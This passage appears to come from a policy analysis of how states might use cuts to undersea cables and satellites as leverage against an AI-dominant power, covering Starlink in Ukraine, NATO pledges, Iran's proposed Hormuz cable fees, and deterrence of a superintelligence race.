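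Between 20 and 30 per cent of data flows cross a Chinese-owned cable. In the simulation, an embargo by China did less harm, and the harm fell mainly on neighbouring Asian economies and some African countries. If China became the AI-dominant power, it would need a much larger network to have the same counter-leverage.

The 70 per cent figure overstates how much traffic the United States could stop. It includes data that use an American cable for only part of their journey, and cables that are only partly American-owned. It is also based on present routes, but carriers would reroute some of the excluded country's data. The figure is a better guide to how much data the United States might be able to intercept, which could help it discover an attack in preparation.

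An embargo is well suited to bargaining because a government can impose it openly and in stages, without using force, and lift it as soon as the other side complies. A threat to exclude a country from the network is therefore easier to believe than a threat to cut cables that many countries share. But the government would need cooperation from the private companies that own the network. Those companies would lose customers and might face lawsuits from foreign partners.

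American counter-leverage is also weakest against some of the states most likely to make threats. Sanctions have already cut Iran and North Korea off from most American business, so there is little left to withdraw. An embargo would do more to discourage a well-connected third country from helping an attacker.

### Russia's threats over Starlink

Since 2022, Russia has threatened commercial satellites that help Ukraine. That October, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" infrastructure might be a legitimate target for retaliation. He did not name a company, but Ukraine's forces were relying heavily on Starlink. The White House said the United States would respond to any attack on its infrastructure.

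The threat did not end Starlink service in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to supply the service. In February 2026 SpaceX went further by working with Ukraine to block Russian troops from using the network.

SpaceX restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography reports that Musk feared a nuclear response and had spoken to Russia's ambassador. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had limited Ukraine's use of it to control drones.

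As of August 2026, Musk had allowed Ukraine to use Starlink only on its own territory, according to Broadband Breakfast. In late July, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Trump and other American officials to help Ukraine get permission to use Starlink to guide drones to targets inside Russia.

By Musk's account, fear of escalation influenced the decision over Crimea. But he feared a wider war, which Russia could threaten without being able to destroy satellites. SpaceX also had other reasons to limit the use of Starlink. Musk has said that American sanctions prevented the company from providing service in Crimea, and in October 2022 he complained about the cost of supporting Ukraine. Because SpaceX sells civilian internet access around the world, it also has a commercial reason not to look like an arms supplier. The slowdown of military Starlink in autumn 2026 reportedly followed orders from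 the White House.

The public record therefore contains little evidence that threats against satellites changed what SpaceX or the American government did. Russia's close approach to the ICEYE satellite in October 2026 was a more pointed warning than Vorontsov's speech, since it showed that Russia could act. But Russia did not explain the manoeuvre or say what ICEYE could do to avoid another. ICEYE would have had to guess what Russia wanted from its earlier complaints about satellites that help Ukraine.

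### What the United States and NATO say they would do

The United States has promised to respond to attacks on satellites without saying how. The National Space Policy of December 2020 says the United States will meet deliberate interference with its own or its allies' space systems with a response "at a time, place, manner, and domain of our choosing". "Domain" means the response need not take place in space, so a state with few satellites could still lose ships, bases or access to banks.

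NATO's leaders declared in June 2021 that an attack in space could lead them to invoke Article 5, the promise to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. They would decide case by case. On cables, the alliance, which includes the United States, has promised a "united and determined response" to any deliberate attack on members' critical infrastructure. It first used those words after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, and its leaders repeated them in 2023.

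It is less clear whether Article 5 would cover a cable. The treaty lists members' territory, forces, ships and aircraft as protected, but does not mention privately owned cables in international waters. Members could still decide that a large attack counted. A cable in the Persian Gulf would be well outside the treaty area.

Vague promises to retaliate have advantages. If a government announced that it would use force after the tenth broken cable, its enemies could conclude that it was safe to cut nine. But vagueness also encourages small attacks, because the attacker can reasonably expect no more than patrols, protests and the prosecution of a ship's crew. The promises are more believable as a warning against a large attack, because the victim would have less doubt about who was responsible and more reason to retaliate. An attack on missile-warning satellites would be the most dangerous,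 since the victim might take it for the start of a nuclear war.

### Small demands and large ones

A small demand is easy to grant, but few governments would believe that a state would start a war over it. In May 2026, media linked to the IRGC called for Iran to charge fees on cables through the Strait of Hormuz (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables as new lever*). On 9 May, a military spokesman said Iran would charge them.

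Takshashila Institution's *IRGC's Proposed Fee Regime on Subsea Cables* (2026) explains why the demand was weak. International law recognises no right for coastal states to charge such fees, and sanctions bar the cables' owners from paying the IRGC. Iran could enforce the charge only through acts of war. Paying might also encourage other coastal states to ask for money, so giving way would cost more than the fee.

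Iran's announcement may still have had an effect. According to The National (2026), the maritime data company Windward said the announcement led Alcatel Submarine Networks, a French company that lays and repairs cables, to pause repairs in the region. Alcatel had not responded to the newspaper's questions. If Windward was right, a threat alone can make later faults last longer, which is useful for harassment but would not bring in any fees.

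A state facing conquest has little left to protect by holding back, so its threats are easier to believe. But the invader has probably already accepted the risk of heavy losses, so a temporary loss of data may not change its mind. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Winter-Levy that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners' core interests, even against the first country to build human-level AI. A nuclear-armed state therefore has a much stronger threat than cutting cables. A state without nuclear weapons would do better to disrupt the satellite services the invading force needs.

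Weisiger also points out that military superiority does not guarantee political success. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq even though it had enough military power. A weaker state can make conquest unattractive by being hard to govern, without attacking cables or satellites.

The hardest demand to win would be that the dominant power stop pursuing a decisive AI lead. Suppose the lead would add one percentage point to its annual growth. Its output would be about 1 per cent higher after one year and 10 per cent higher after ten than it would have been without the lead. The gains over the decade would total roughly 55 per cent of a year's output, compared with a loss of 1 per cent in the worst row of the bargaining example. A government that expected such gains, or feared that a rival would overtake it, would have good reason to endure the cable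 cuts and keep building.

A more direct threat might do better. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which rivals deter a race to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field) by threatening the data centres needed to build it. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and breaks the argument into three steps:

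- China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent likely).
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If that happens, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying Delaney's estimates for the steps gives about 25 per cent, though these are one researcher's judgements. At the third step, Delaney gives the United States a 40 per cent chance of refusing to back down even after attacks on AI development itself. Refusal should be more likely after cuts to undersea cables, which would barely slow that development.

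Delaney also says it would be hard to tell when the threat applies. AI progress has no single moment comparable to a missile launch, so the leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. The United States might also assume China was bluffing, because China has issued "final warnings" before that came to nothing. But Delaney argues that an unclear limit can still make a government cautious, and that China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and escalating gradually.

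Cutting cables could be one of those early steps. It is less likely to kill people than missile strikes on data centres, and China could stop after each cut to negotiate. But gradual escalation would give the United States time to reroute traffic, guard its remaining cables and continue building its models.
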